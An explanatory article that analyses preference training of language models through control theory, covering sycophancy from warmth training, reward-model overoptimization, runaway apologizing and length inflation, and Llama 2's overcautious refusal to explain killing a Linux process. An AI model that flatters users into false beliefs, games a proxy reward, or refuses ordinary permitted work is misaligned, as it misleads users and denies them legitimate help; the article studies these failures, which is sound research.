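# Overshoot and setpoint control in preference training of language models

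## Preference training and feedback control: the basics

Preference training is the stage of building a chatbot in which developers adjust a language model according to judgements of which responses are better. They use it to shape traits such as warmth, caution and length, and they usually want a moderate amount of each. For example, a developer might find a chatbot curt and train it to be somewhat warmer. The chatbot becomes warmer, but it also starts to flatter users by telling them that their mistaken beliefs are correct.

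Control theory is the branch of engineering that deals with holding a measured quantity at a chosen value, or target. Engineers call going past the target overshoot, and for simple systems they can calculate its size in advance. They can reduce it with remedies such as lower gain or more damping. Flattery in a language model can resemble overshoot, but whether the same remedies work depends on whether the training process has a target. Damping helps a system that swings around a target to settle, but only slows the drift of a system that has none.

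Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, produced sycophantic models in a controlled experiment. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 responses in a warmer style while keeping the facts, and trained five models on the result. The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false belief. They also made more factual errors when the user voiced no belief, by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. When three of the original models were instead trained on cold, neutral rewrites, they lost little or no accuracy, so the warmth itself probably caused the loss of accuracy. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, rather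 than training on people's preferences. It therefore links warmth to sycophancy but doesn't show how preference training produces too much of either.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers collect comparisons to stand in for a goal that no one can state as a loss function, such as being "pleasantly warm". For each comparison, a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer gathers many thousands of these choices.

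The next step turns the choices into a score. A reward model is a second network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x, y). Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the difference between two scores to the chance that a rater prefers one response to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

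A score difference of 1 corresponds to raters choosing the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 to about 95%. Only differences matter, so the scale has no natural zero and no mark for "warm enough". If raters saw and rejected many overly warm responses, the score may still peak at moderate warmth. If they mostly chose between curt and friendly responses, the score may keep rising with warmth.

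Reinforcement learning comes last. The language model writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Because the score is only a stand-in for quality, training that pushes it too far makes responses worse (researchers call this overoptimization), and developers therefore charge the model for moving away from its starting point. In Lambert's notation the objective is, in slightly simplified form,

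$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. The KL divergence is the average, over responses sampled from π, of the logarithm of each response's probability under π divided by its probability under π_ref. It is not strictly a distance, though people often call it one, because it lacks some of the formal properties of a distance, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes drift from the reference model.

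This objective has an exact solution, at least on paper. The best possible model is the reference model with every response reweighted by its score:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, the optimal model produces the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often when β = 0.1. β therefore strongly affects how much the finished model favors whatever the reward model scores highly, including warmth, but the formula has no term for how much warmth the developer intended.

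According to Lambert, OpenAI's recipe for InstructGPT, which became standard around the launch of ChatGPT, started with roughly 10,000 instruction-following examples, then used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Recipes have grown a good deal since. As of 2026, the leading models go through many rounds of training, and some developers train nine or more specialist models and then distil them into one. Preference training is one of several stages in these pipelines, and a trait like warmth can shift at any of them.

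Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, pursues the same objective by a shorter route. As Lambert explains, it needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning algorithm. The idea is to run the formula for the optimal model backwards. If the best model for a given reward is the reference model reweighted by that reward, then any trained model implies a reward of its own, namely β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Comparisons always pit two responses to the same prompt against each other, so the extra term cancels. Developers can put the implied reward straight into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust the model until it fits the raters' choices:

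$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where y_w is the response the rater preferred and y_l the one the rater rejected. The reference model and β are both still there.

Flattery can enter this pipeline through the comparisons. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the route for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for the three-step version. When the penalty on drift is strong, the change in how often the model agrees with a user's false belief is approximately

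$$\Delta(\text{agreement}) \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\text{agreement},\, r\big)$$

with the covariance taken over responses from the reference model. (They use β for the reciprocal of the KL coefficient, so their version multiplies where this one divides.) If agreeing responses tend to score higher than correcting ones, training produces more agreement, and a lower β produces more still. The tilt in the scores comes from raters who, on balance, favour the response that sides with the user, whether because it feels supportive or because they share the misconception.

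To see how common the tilt is, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them all with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then drew several responses per prompt and kept only the top-scoring one, a substitute for training that takes less compute. As the number of draws increased, flattery rose on the tilted prompts and fell on the rest. People who blame preference training for flattery in general tend to leave out this decrease. The covariance formula holds only for gentle optimization. Under strong optimization, rare responses with very high scores can dominate the result and even reverse its direction.

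### The parts of a feedback loop

A thermostat illustrates most of the terms needed for the comparison. The temperature someone sets, say 70°F, is the setpoint. A thermometer measures the room's temperature, and the error is the setpoint minus that measurement. The controller is the rule that converts the error into an action, here an amount of heat. The system being controlled is the room, including its radiator and draughty windows. This is a feedback loop because the heat changes the temperature, which changes the next error and therefore the next amount of heat. A heater on a timer has no such loop, so it will keep warming a room that is already too hot.

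How well the loop behaves also depends on its gain and delay. Gain is the strength of the response, such as how many watts the controller adds for each degree of error. Delay is the time between an action and its effect on the measurement. A radiator takes a while to warm up and stays hot after the thermostat switches it off, so the room can drift past 70°F.

Lambert also uses a thermostat set to 70°F to introduce reinforcement learning. The example has two loops. In the fast loop, the thermostat reads the temperature and switches the heater minute by minute. In the slow loop, a learning algorithm discovers the rule "on below 70, off otherwise" over many episodes of trial and error. Preference training mostly lacks the fast loop, because the model gets a prompt, writes one response and receives one score, and the response does not (in the standard setup) determine the next prompt. The slow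 loop remains, so in control theory terms, time means training steps, the system being controlled is the model in training, and the measured quantity is some average of its behaviour.

*When control meets large language models*, a 2026 survey, reports the view that human preference feedback is a "closed-loop supervisory signal". This is right in the sense that what the model writes affects how training changes it next. But a closed loop need not have a setpoint, and can instead push a score upward for as long as it runs.

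Most industrial controllers are PID controllers, which add up three responses to the error e:

$$u = K_p\, e + K_i \int e \, dt + K_d \frac{de}{dt}$$

The proportional term, P, responds to the present error. On its own, it usually leaves the system short of the setpoint. Say it is 30°F outside, the house loses 50 watts for every degree of difference between inside and outside, and the controller supplies 200 watts for every degree below a setpoint of 70°F. The room settles at 62°F, because a smaller error would not produce enough heat to cover the losses. Doubling the gain to 400 watts per degree raises the room only to about 65.6°F.

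The integral term, I, fixes this by adding up the error over time. While the room is below 70°F, the total grows and the heat increases, so the room cannot settle at any other temperature. But the total is still large when the room reaches 70°F, and it shrinks only while the room is above the setpoint.

The derivative term, D, responds to how fast the error is changing. When the room is warming quickly, it reduces the heat before the room reaches the setpoint. It also reacts to noise in the thermometer's readings, so engineers often use little of it or leave it out.

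Constrained optimization has its own integral controller, under another name. Suppose a developer wants the highest reward available while keeping some measured cost c, say the rate of flattery, at or below a limit d. The usual method subtracts a penalty λ(c − d) from the reward and updates the weight λ as training goes on:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(c - d)\big)$$

The weight λ is a Lagrange multiplier. It rises while flattery exceeds the limit d and falls while flattery is below it, and α sets how fast it changes. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) pointed out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that this is integral control, with d as the setpoint. Apart from the floor at zero, λ is a running total of past errors. The paper deals with safety limits for simulated robots, but the update rule is the same whatever the cost measures.

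### Why some systems pass their setpoint

The simplest feedback system moves toward its setpoint r at a speed proportional to the remaining gap:

$$x' = k\,(r - x), \qquad x(t) = r - (r - x_0)\,e^{-kt}$$

This is a first-order system because its equation contains only the first derivative of x. If the setpoint r is constant, x never overshoots it, however large the gain k. To pass r, x would first have to reach it, and its speed there is zero. A higher gain makes the approach faster but doesn't change its shape.

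The warmth scores that Ibrahim and colleagues recorded rose steeply over the first two of ten passes through the training data and then levelled off. One plausible reason is that the models were learning to imitate the rewritten responses, and so moved toward the level of warmth in those responses. A curve that levels off is not evidence that anyone chose the level. Once their warmth had levelled off, the models were noticeably worse at correcting users who were wrong.

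Overshoot needs something more than a gap and a gain. The standard model is the second-order system, which the lecture notes of IIT Hyderabad write in the same form:

$$x'' + 2\zeta\omega\, x' + \omega^2 x = \omega^2 r$$

The natural frequency ω sets how fast the system moves, and the damping ratio ζ sets how quickly its swings die away. Because of the x″ term, the system has momentum and can still be moving when it reaches the setpoint. If ζ is 1 or more, a system that starts from rest approaches the setpoint without crossing it. If ζ is between 0 and 1, the system is underdamped, and it overshoots and oscillates after a sudden setpoint change, as the University of Illinois' *Second-Order Step Response* notes explain.

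The size of the first overshoot, as a fraction of the change in setpoint, depends on ζ alone. The formula appears in the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* notes:

$$M = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\pi\zeta}{\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}\right)$$

The overshoot is about 16% at ζ = 0.5 and about 53% at ζ = 0.2. If someone raises a thermostat from 60°F to 70°F, with ζ = 0.5 the room peaks near 71.6°F and then settles with very little further oscillation. With ζ = 0.2 it peaks at 75.3°F, falls to 67.2°F, rises again to about 71.5°F and keeps oscillating, with each swing about half the size of the one before. An engineer would look for this regular shrinking in a record of measurements before calling a system underdamped, because a single peak is weak evidence.

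The thermostat also shows where a second-order equation can come from when nothing in the system has mass. Give the house a heat capacity C and a rate of heat loss L per degree, and control it with the integral term only. Writing down the heat balance and differentiating once gives

$$C\,T'' + L\,T' + K_i\,T = K_i\, r, \qquad \zeta = \frac{L}{2\sqrt{K_i C}}$$

The room by itself is a first-order system. The accumulated error adds a second state variable, which keeps driving the temperature after the room has reached the setpoint, so the combined system can oscillate. Quadrupling the integral gain halves the damping ratio ζ. Raising the gain by a factor of 6.25 lowers ζ from 0.5 to 0.2 and increases the overshoot from 16% to 53%. Too much gain therefore causes overshoot in this system, but not in the first-order one above.

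Delay can cause overshoot, just as inertia can. If the first-order system responds to a measurement that is τ out of date, it starts to overshoot once kτ exceeds about 0.37, and its oscillations grow once kτ exceeds about 1.57. Corrections made in separate steps behave similarly, because each correction stays in force until the next measurement. If every step removes a fraction k of the error, the error halves at each step for both k = 0.5 and k = 1.5, but at k = 1.5 it also changes sign, so the system lands alternately above and below its target. Above k = 2, the error grows with each step.

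### Three conditions and three loops

Calling a training process underdamped therefore implies three things about it. First, the loop contains a setpoint, meaning that the desired value is used to calculate each correction. A target that exists only in the developer's head or in a planning document does not count. Second, a force pushes the system back toward the setpoint from either side, so the push reverses direction when the system passes the setpoint. Third, the system has inertia or delay, without which it would slow to a halt at the setpoint as the first-order system does. A bath with the taps left running passes the depth the bather wanted, but it meets none of these conditions, and turning the taps down would only delay the overflow.

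Preference training contains at least three loops that people might have in mind when they talk about overshoot, and they need separate tests.

The simplest case is a run with a fixed reward. The developer freezes the reward model, picks a value of β and trains. The KL penalty pulls the model back toward the reference model, the curt chatbot the developer started with, rather than toward the moderate warmth the developer wanted. Training can settle where the penalty balances the reward, and the model at that point may be more or less warm than the developer intended.

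In a run with an adapting penalty, the training software measures a quantity such as KL divergence or a rate of flattery, compares it with a target and adjusts the penalty's weight accordingly. The target is a setpoint written explicitly into the code, and if the weight is a Lagrange multiplier, it accumulates past errors as the integral-only thermostat does. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar controller to shift weight between components of the preference signal when training starts to rely heavily on one of them, and it reports damped fluctuations rather than a smooth approach.

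The release loop is much slower. A company releases a model, hears from users that it flatters them (as happened with a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025), changes the training and releases again. The controller is a group of people reading complaints and evaluation results, and the delay is the time they take to notice a problem, agree on its cause and retrain. They make each correction in one large step, without knowing the gain beforehand.

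## What a single training run does to a behaviour

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the founding measurement of training runs against a fixed reward. Tracking the true quality of the responses would normally mean paying people to rate new ones at each stage. To avoid that cost, Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true quality.

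Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, they used the proxy to select the highest-scoring of n responses. In reinforcement learning, they updated the language model itself with an algorithm called PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty.

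With both methods the proxy reward kept climbing, while the gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell. Two short formulas fit the gold reward R, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

$$R_{\text{bon}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy, and this β is not the KL coefficient. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the improvement fades. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still fit when they later extended n to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the start, where its slope is infinite.

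### Where the gold reward peaks

Setting the slope of each formula to zero gives the distance at which quality is highest:

$$d^{*}_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d^{*}_{\text{RL}} = e^{\,\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

The peak heights are α²/4β for best-of-n and βd* for reinforcement learning. The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance under best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance under reinforcement learning.

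The constants in these examples are invented. For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at 1 (in standard deviations of the gold score) when d = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 responses. Picking the best of 22,000 lowers the gold reward to 0.75, and picking the best of 24 million lowers it to zero. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4. When d is twice its value at the peak, 61% of the gain is left.

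Better reward models move the peak to a higher KL divergence. In the reinforcement learning runs, α hardly depended on the size of the proxy, while β shrank smoothly as proxies grew. The peak's position depends exponentially on α/β, so a modest change in β moves it far. In the example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20. The size of the language model mattered much less. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence.

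More comparisons help too, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{K,\ \log M\}}$$

where K is the KL divergence a developer allows and M the number of comparisons. Beyond a KL divergence of about log M, the data cannot support any further gain. The peak gold reward in their experiments closely followed √log M. If that holds further out, repeating the improvement they got from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take more than a billion. (A plain log M fitted nearly as well, and would put the figure at 150 million.) They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, so nobody should assume that the same numbers carry over to reinforcement learning.

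### Passing the good region without returning

A gold reward curve rises, peaks and falls as a plot of overshoot would, but it shows quality, while overshoot concerns position. Quality can rise and fall while the model keeps moving in one direction, just as someone walking over a hill gains height and then loses it. KL divergence measures position in these runs, and Gao and colleagues found that it grew approximately monotonically with training steps, so the model passed through the region where its responses were best and kept moving away from it.

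Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The fitted formula can therefore also predict how the gold reward changes over a run. If the gold reward peaks at step 1,000, about 61% of the peak gain remains at step 2,000, and none remains shortly after step 2,700. At that point the responses are only as good as they were before training, although the model is further from its starting point than at any earlier step.

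A run of this kind fails the first two conditions for underdamping. It has no setpoint, because its updates don't depend on the gold reward or the distance at which that reward peaks. It also has no force that reverses past the peak, because the proxy reward is still rising there and training keeps pushing in the same direction. At half the speed, a run that passes the peak at step 1,000 would, to a first approximation, pass the same peak at step 2,000.

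PPO already contains something like damping. It limits how far each update can move the model from a recent copy of itself, which slows the model's movement without pulling it toward any fixed position. Gao and colleagues note that this makes the KL divergence grow much more slowly. They also saw signs that it led to less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty did, though they could not explain why. It may therefore be slightly too pessimistic to say that damping only delays the problem.

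It is worth asking why quality falls at all, since a noisy proxy alone would not do it. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality X plus independent, normally distributed noise Z. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points of true quality. With equal amounts of signal and noise, half of every gain is real. That is disappointing, but quality still never goes down. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to the reward model being wrong about responses unlike those it trained on. Their example is length: if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may go on adding points for length well past the stage where extra length helps.

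### A penalty that acted like early stopping

A KL penalty provides a restoring force, at least toward the reference model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared this penalty with a bonus for varied output, which some developers use instead. The KL term grows as the model drifts and pulls it back, while the bonus provides "no analogous restoring force". In well-tuned runs with the penalty, the KL divergence grew at first and then rose slowly. With the bonus, it rose about linearly for two model sizes, and for a third, a similar amount of drift came with severe overoptimization.

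Gao and colleagues tried several strengths of KL penalty and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved, measured by KL divergence. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward. It mainly made the run settle earlier along the same path, which they liken to early stopping. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before a run.

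A rough calculation shows why the settling point and the best point can differ. Gao and colleagues observed that proxy reward eventually grows about linearly in d. Call the slope a, and call the KL coefficient b, since β is already in use. The run then maximizes ad − bd², which is highest at d = a/(2b). The gold reward peaks at a distance that depends on the fitted α and β, which don't appear in a/(2b). The two distances therefore match only if the developer happens to choose the right b or searches for it. Some software adjusts b during the run, but it does so to reach a chosen KL divergence rather than a level of quality.

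The penalty can also stop improvement too early. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used an online version of DPO to train models to write stories, with a judge model comparing fresh pairs of stories at every step. They measured quality as an Elo rating, using a 32-billion-parameter gold judge trained on Reddit votes. The model's rating stayed below 400 with a KL coefficient of 0.1 but passed 1,100 with a coefficient of 0.002. All the runs in that comparison were fairly short, so the lower coefficient may not have had time to do damage.

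Results from longer runs in the same work varied with the judge. When a 4-billion-parameter judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, a language model of the same size climbed to a rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, a 300-point gap means the peak version would win about 85% of comparisons with the final one. By step 460, a run with an off-the-shelf judge had overtaken it. Most of the other runs did better. The six best configurations all peaked between steps 420 and 460, at or near the end of training, so it is unclear whether they would have declined later.

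With the reasoning judge, larger language models also peaked sooner: around step 130 for one with 8 billion parameters, around step 320 for one with 4 billion, and near the end of the run for smaller ones. Gao and colleagues compared peaks by KL divergence rather than by step, so their results conflict with this less than they seem to. A developer who picks a stopping step on a small model and reuses it on a large one could stop far too late.

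A behaviour can already have gone too far when the gold reward is at its peak. In one of the successful configurations, Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version opened with the same line. The judge compared stories in pairs, so it could not detect that they had all become alike.

### Apologies, one behaviour followed past its useful level

Overall quality is an average over many behaviours, but a developer's complaint is usually about one of them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained an apology. During reinforcement learning, these inflated scores kept steering the language model toward apologizing, and the run collapsed. Apologies are welcome after a mistake, and the comparisons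 presumably contained some good ones, but a reward model that has learned only to score apologies highly will not give unnecessary ones a lower score.

In *Lecture 9*, Lambert lists over-apologizing, hedging and flattery as common habits of early chat models. Not all such habits come from training that overshot its target. The best-known case of excessive caution is the Llama 2 chat model, which refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. Lambert attributes such failures largely to an overly cautious period of development. If that is right, the training may have produced roughly the behaviour its developers intended.

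The apology case can be worked out exactly if an apology adds a fixed amount to whatever score the response would otherwise receive. Suppose the bonus is 1 point and 5% of the reference model's responses contain an apology. The formula for the optimal model from the previous section then multiplies the odds of an apology by e raised to 1/b, where b is the KL coefficient. About 51% of responses contain an apology when b is 1/3, 95% when it is 1/6, and 99.9% when it is 0.1. A developer who wanted apologies in 20% of responses would need a coefficient of about 0.64, but the calculation does not single out any level between 5% and 100%.

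The same reasoning covers behaviours that come in degrees. Write s for 1/b, the strength of optimization, and π_s for the optimal model at that strength. For any measurable behaviour m,

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[m] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_s}(m, r)$$

The covariance formula of Shapira and colleagues is the special case of this equation at the start of the run, where s is close to zero. Later, the covariance must be taken over the responses the model writes at that point. The behaviour keeps increasing as long as responses with more of it score higher, and starts to decrease only if the covariance becomes negative.

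### Length, the best-documented curve

Length is the easiest behaviour to plot because a computer can count it. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a preference reward with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The average response to a set of test prompts kept growing throughout training, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

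*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) records similar growth in response length when the reward came from models grading answers to legal and financial questions, with no effective KL penalty. Average length rose from about 1,900 tokens on the legal questions and 2,400 on the financial ones to about 4,900. It levelled off there only because the software cut off every response at 5,000 tokens, so the plateau is not evidence of a setpoint. By the end, between 35% and 96% of responses were reaching that limit. In one other run in the same work, responses shrank from 808 tokens to about one.

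*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) provides the most informative comparison. The reward was a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish expert responses from the model's own. In one run the developers froze the discriminator, and average response length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens. By the end of training, the frozen discriminator scored the model's responses above the experts' more than 90% of the time. In a matched run the developers kept retraining the discriminator on the model's latest responses, and average length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens.

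Both discriminators used length as a clue. The retrained one could start counting length against a response once the model wrote more than the experts did, and the frozen one could not. Retraining in effect supplied a setpoint, the experts' typical length, with a force toward it from either side. It also gave better responses, which won 84% of direct comparisons with those from the frozen run. (Retraining an ordinary reward model between rounds reduces overoptimization as well, though *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that the benefit levels off after about three rounds.)

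Length sometimes comes back down within a run. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, a second version of the reward scaled down the scores of longer responses. Length rose early in training, then fell and finished at 1,178 tokens, almost exactly where it began, while the model's score on the test prompts improved from 77.2 to 92.8. This is the closest thing to overshoot in any of these runs, but two slow processes can produce a single rise and fall without inertia. This can happen if the pressure to improve content acts first and the pressure to shorten responses takes over once most responses in a group are good.

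*GeometryZero* (2025) reports a curve even more suggestive of oscillation, though it comes from training models to solve geometry problems rather than from preference training. Response length rose, fell and then rose again. The paper's explanation is that the models first learned the required format, then learned to cut redundant text, and then learned more elaborate reasoning. Learning different things in sequence gives no reason to expect swings that shrink regularly, as they would in an underdamped system.

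### Flattery, measured only between stages

Flattery is harder to count, and published measurements mostly compare a model before and after each training stage. The literature from 2025 and 2026 seems to have no curves that track flattery or hedging step by step through a preference-training run.

Stage-by-stage results differ on where the increase in flattery begins. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed three families of models across all training stages, and flattery increased overall in every family. For two of them, SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, most of the increase came before preference training. The preference stage then left SmolLM3 unchanged and added 7.2 percentage points for Tülu 3. On one test, SmolLM3's rate was 24.5% before supervised fine-tuning and 53.4% after it, both below the original base model's rate. The training data changed between these three measurements, so the fall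 and subsequent rise do not show that the behaviour was oscillating.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found the opposite pattern in OLMo-3, where flattery emerged during DPO. Training the model only to imitate preferred responses produced less than half of the increase. All six methods that also pushed the model away from rejected responses produced at least as much flattery as DPO. Preference training can therefore add flattery, but the amount varies considerably between recipes, and a developer who adjusts only preference training may be correcting the wrong stage.

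### Momentum and delay inside the optimizer

The remaining condition for underdamping is inertia or delay, and training runs have some of both. Delay enters when a slightly outdated copy of the model writes the responses used for training. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) derives an equation for this situation. Near the point where training would settle, the gap between the model and that point behaves like a damped oscillator driven by noise, and it becomes unstable if the developer refreshes the copy too rarely. The equation has a damping ratio, but it describes only the last part of the approach and relies on simplifying assumptions about small steps and averaged behaviour. Nobody seems to have fitted a damping ratio to data from an actual preference-training run.

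Inertia comes from momentum, a standard feature of the optimizers that update a network. The optimizer carries over a fraction μ of its previous step, commonly 0.9, and adds the new gradient to it. Consider a single parameter x with a quadratic loss, curvature h, learning rate η and optimum x*:

$$v \leftarrow \mu v - \eta h\,(x - x^{*}), \qquad x \leftarrow x + v$$

Eliminating v leaves an equation for the error e = x − x* that involves two previous steps, the discrete counterpart of a second-order system:

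$$e_{t+1} = (1 + \mu - \eta h)\,e_t - \mu\, e_{t-1}$$

Its solutions oscillate when the polynomial z² − (1 + μ − ηh)z + μ has complex roots, and that starts when

$$\eta h > (1 - \sqrt{\mu})^2$$

With momentum μ = 0.9, a parameter overshoots its optimum when the learning rate times the curvature, ηh, exceeds about 0.0026. At ηh = 0.01, it overshoots by about 15% of its initial distance from the optimum, close to the 16% that the standard formula gives for a damping ratio of 0.5. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with the approximate rule μ = 1 − 2√η, which assumes a curvature of 1. At a learning rate of 0.01, the rule recommends a momentum of 0.8, so 0.9 is slightly underdamped.

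So real optimizers can overshoot in the strict sense, but only briefly. Oscillations shrink by a factor of √μ per step, which halves them about every 13 steps, while the length and quality curves above drift over hundreds of steps. If the loss is a steady slope with no optimum, momentum makes the parameter move up to ten times as fast, and when the slope disappears, the parameter keeps moving for a total of about nine times its last step. Developers mostly train language models with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step separately, so they cannot read ηh directly off the settings, and the exact numbers will differ.

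The swings are also centred on x*, the optimum of the run's training objective, rather than on the developer's target. Suppose a chatbot scores 2 out of 10 for warmth, its developer wants 5, and the reward minus the penalty is highest at 8. With 15% overshoot, warmth peaks at 8.9 and settles at 8. Perfect damping would remove the extra 0.9, but warmth would still settle 3 points above the developer's target.

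## The KL penalty and its adaptive controllers

A run with a fixed KL penalty settles where the penalty balances the reward. Lambert derives the formula for this balance point, the reference model reweighted by the reward, in a few lines. For a single prompt x, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

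Dividing by −β turns this into an expression to minimize:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This would be a KL divergence if the terms in the denominator added up to 1 over all possible responses. They add up to some other number, Z(x). Dividing each of them by Z(x) gives a proper distribution π*, and the expression becomes

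$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*}) - \log Z(x), \qquad \pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) does not depend on the model being trained, and a KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best model is π*.

### Where a fixed β leaves one behaviour

Suppose the reference model flatters the user in 10% of its responses, and flattery earns 1 extra unit of reward whatever else the response contains. Write p₀ for the reference model's rate, p for the trained model's rate and Δ for the bonus. As with the apologies in the previous section, the bonus multiplies the odds:

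$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{\,\Delta/\beta}$$

The optimal model flatters about 45% of the time with β = 0.5 and about 94% of the time with β = 0.2. A developer who wanted 30% would need β near 0.74.

The reward and β affect the result only through their ratio, so a β that suits one reward model can be badly wrong for another. If a retrained reward model gives flattery a bonus of 2 units instead of 1, the developer's β of 0.74 produces 62% flattery rather than 30%. The result also depends on the starting rate. If supervised fine-tuning has already raised flattery to 20%, the original bonus and the same β produce 49%.

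It also helps to look at how the model gets there. Let θ be the log-odds of flattery, log(p/(1−p)). If training simply follows the slope of the objective, then

$$\theta' = p\,(1-p)\,\big[\Delta - \beta\,(\theta - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

The reward pushes upward with constant force and the penalty pulls back with a force that grows with distance from θ_ref, so the two cancel at θ_ref + Δ/β. The system is first-order, so flattery approaches that point without crossing it. A developer who wanted a 30% rate and got 45% should not expect it to come back down, because 45% is the equilibrium for this run.

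Some researchers describe such a run as aiming at a target. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence, so that training approximates the resulting posterior, π*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends viewing the penalized objective as matching a target distribution set by β. This is a fair description of the mathematics, and it explains why the penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring responses. But it doesn't give the developer a behavioural setpoint, because the 45% follows from the reference model, the reward and β, and the desired 30% was not an input to the run.

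### A controller for the KL divergence

A fixed β doesn't guarantee a particular amount of drift. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) trained versions of GPT-2 to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarize articles. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. This made the models hard to compare, since a model that drifts further can get more reward but write less natural text.

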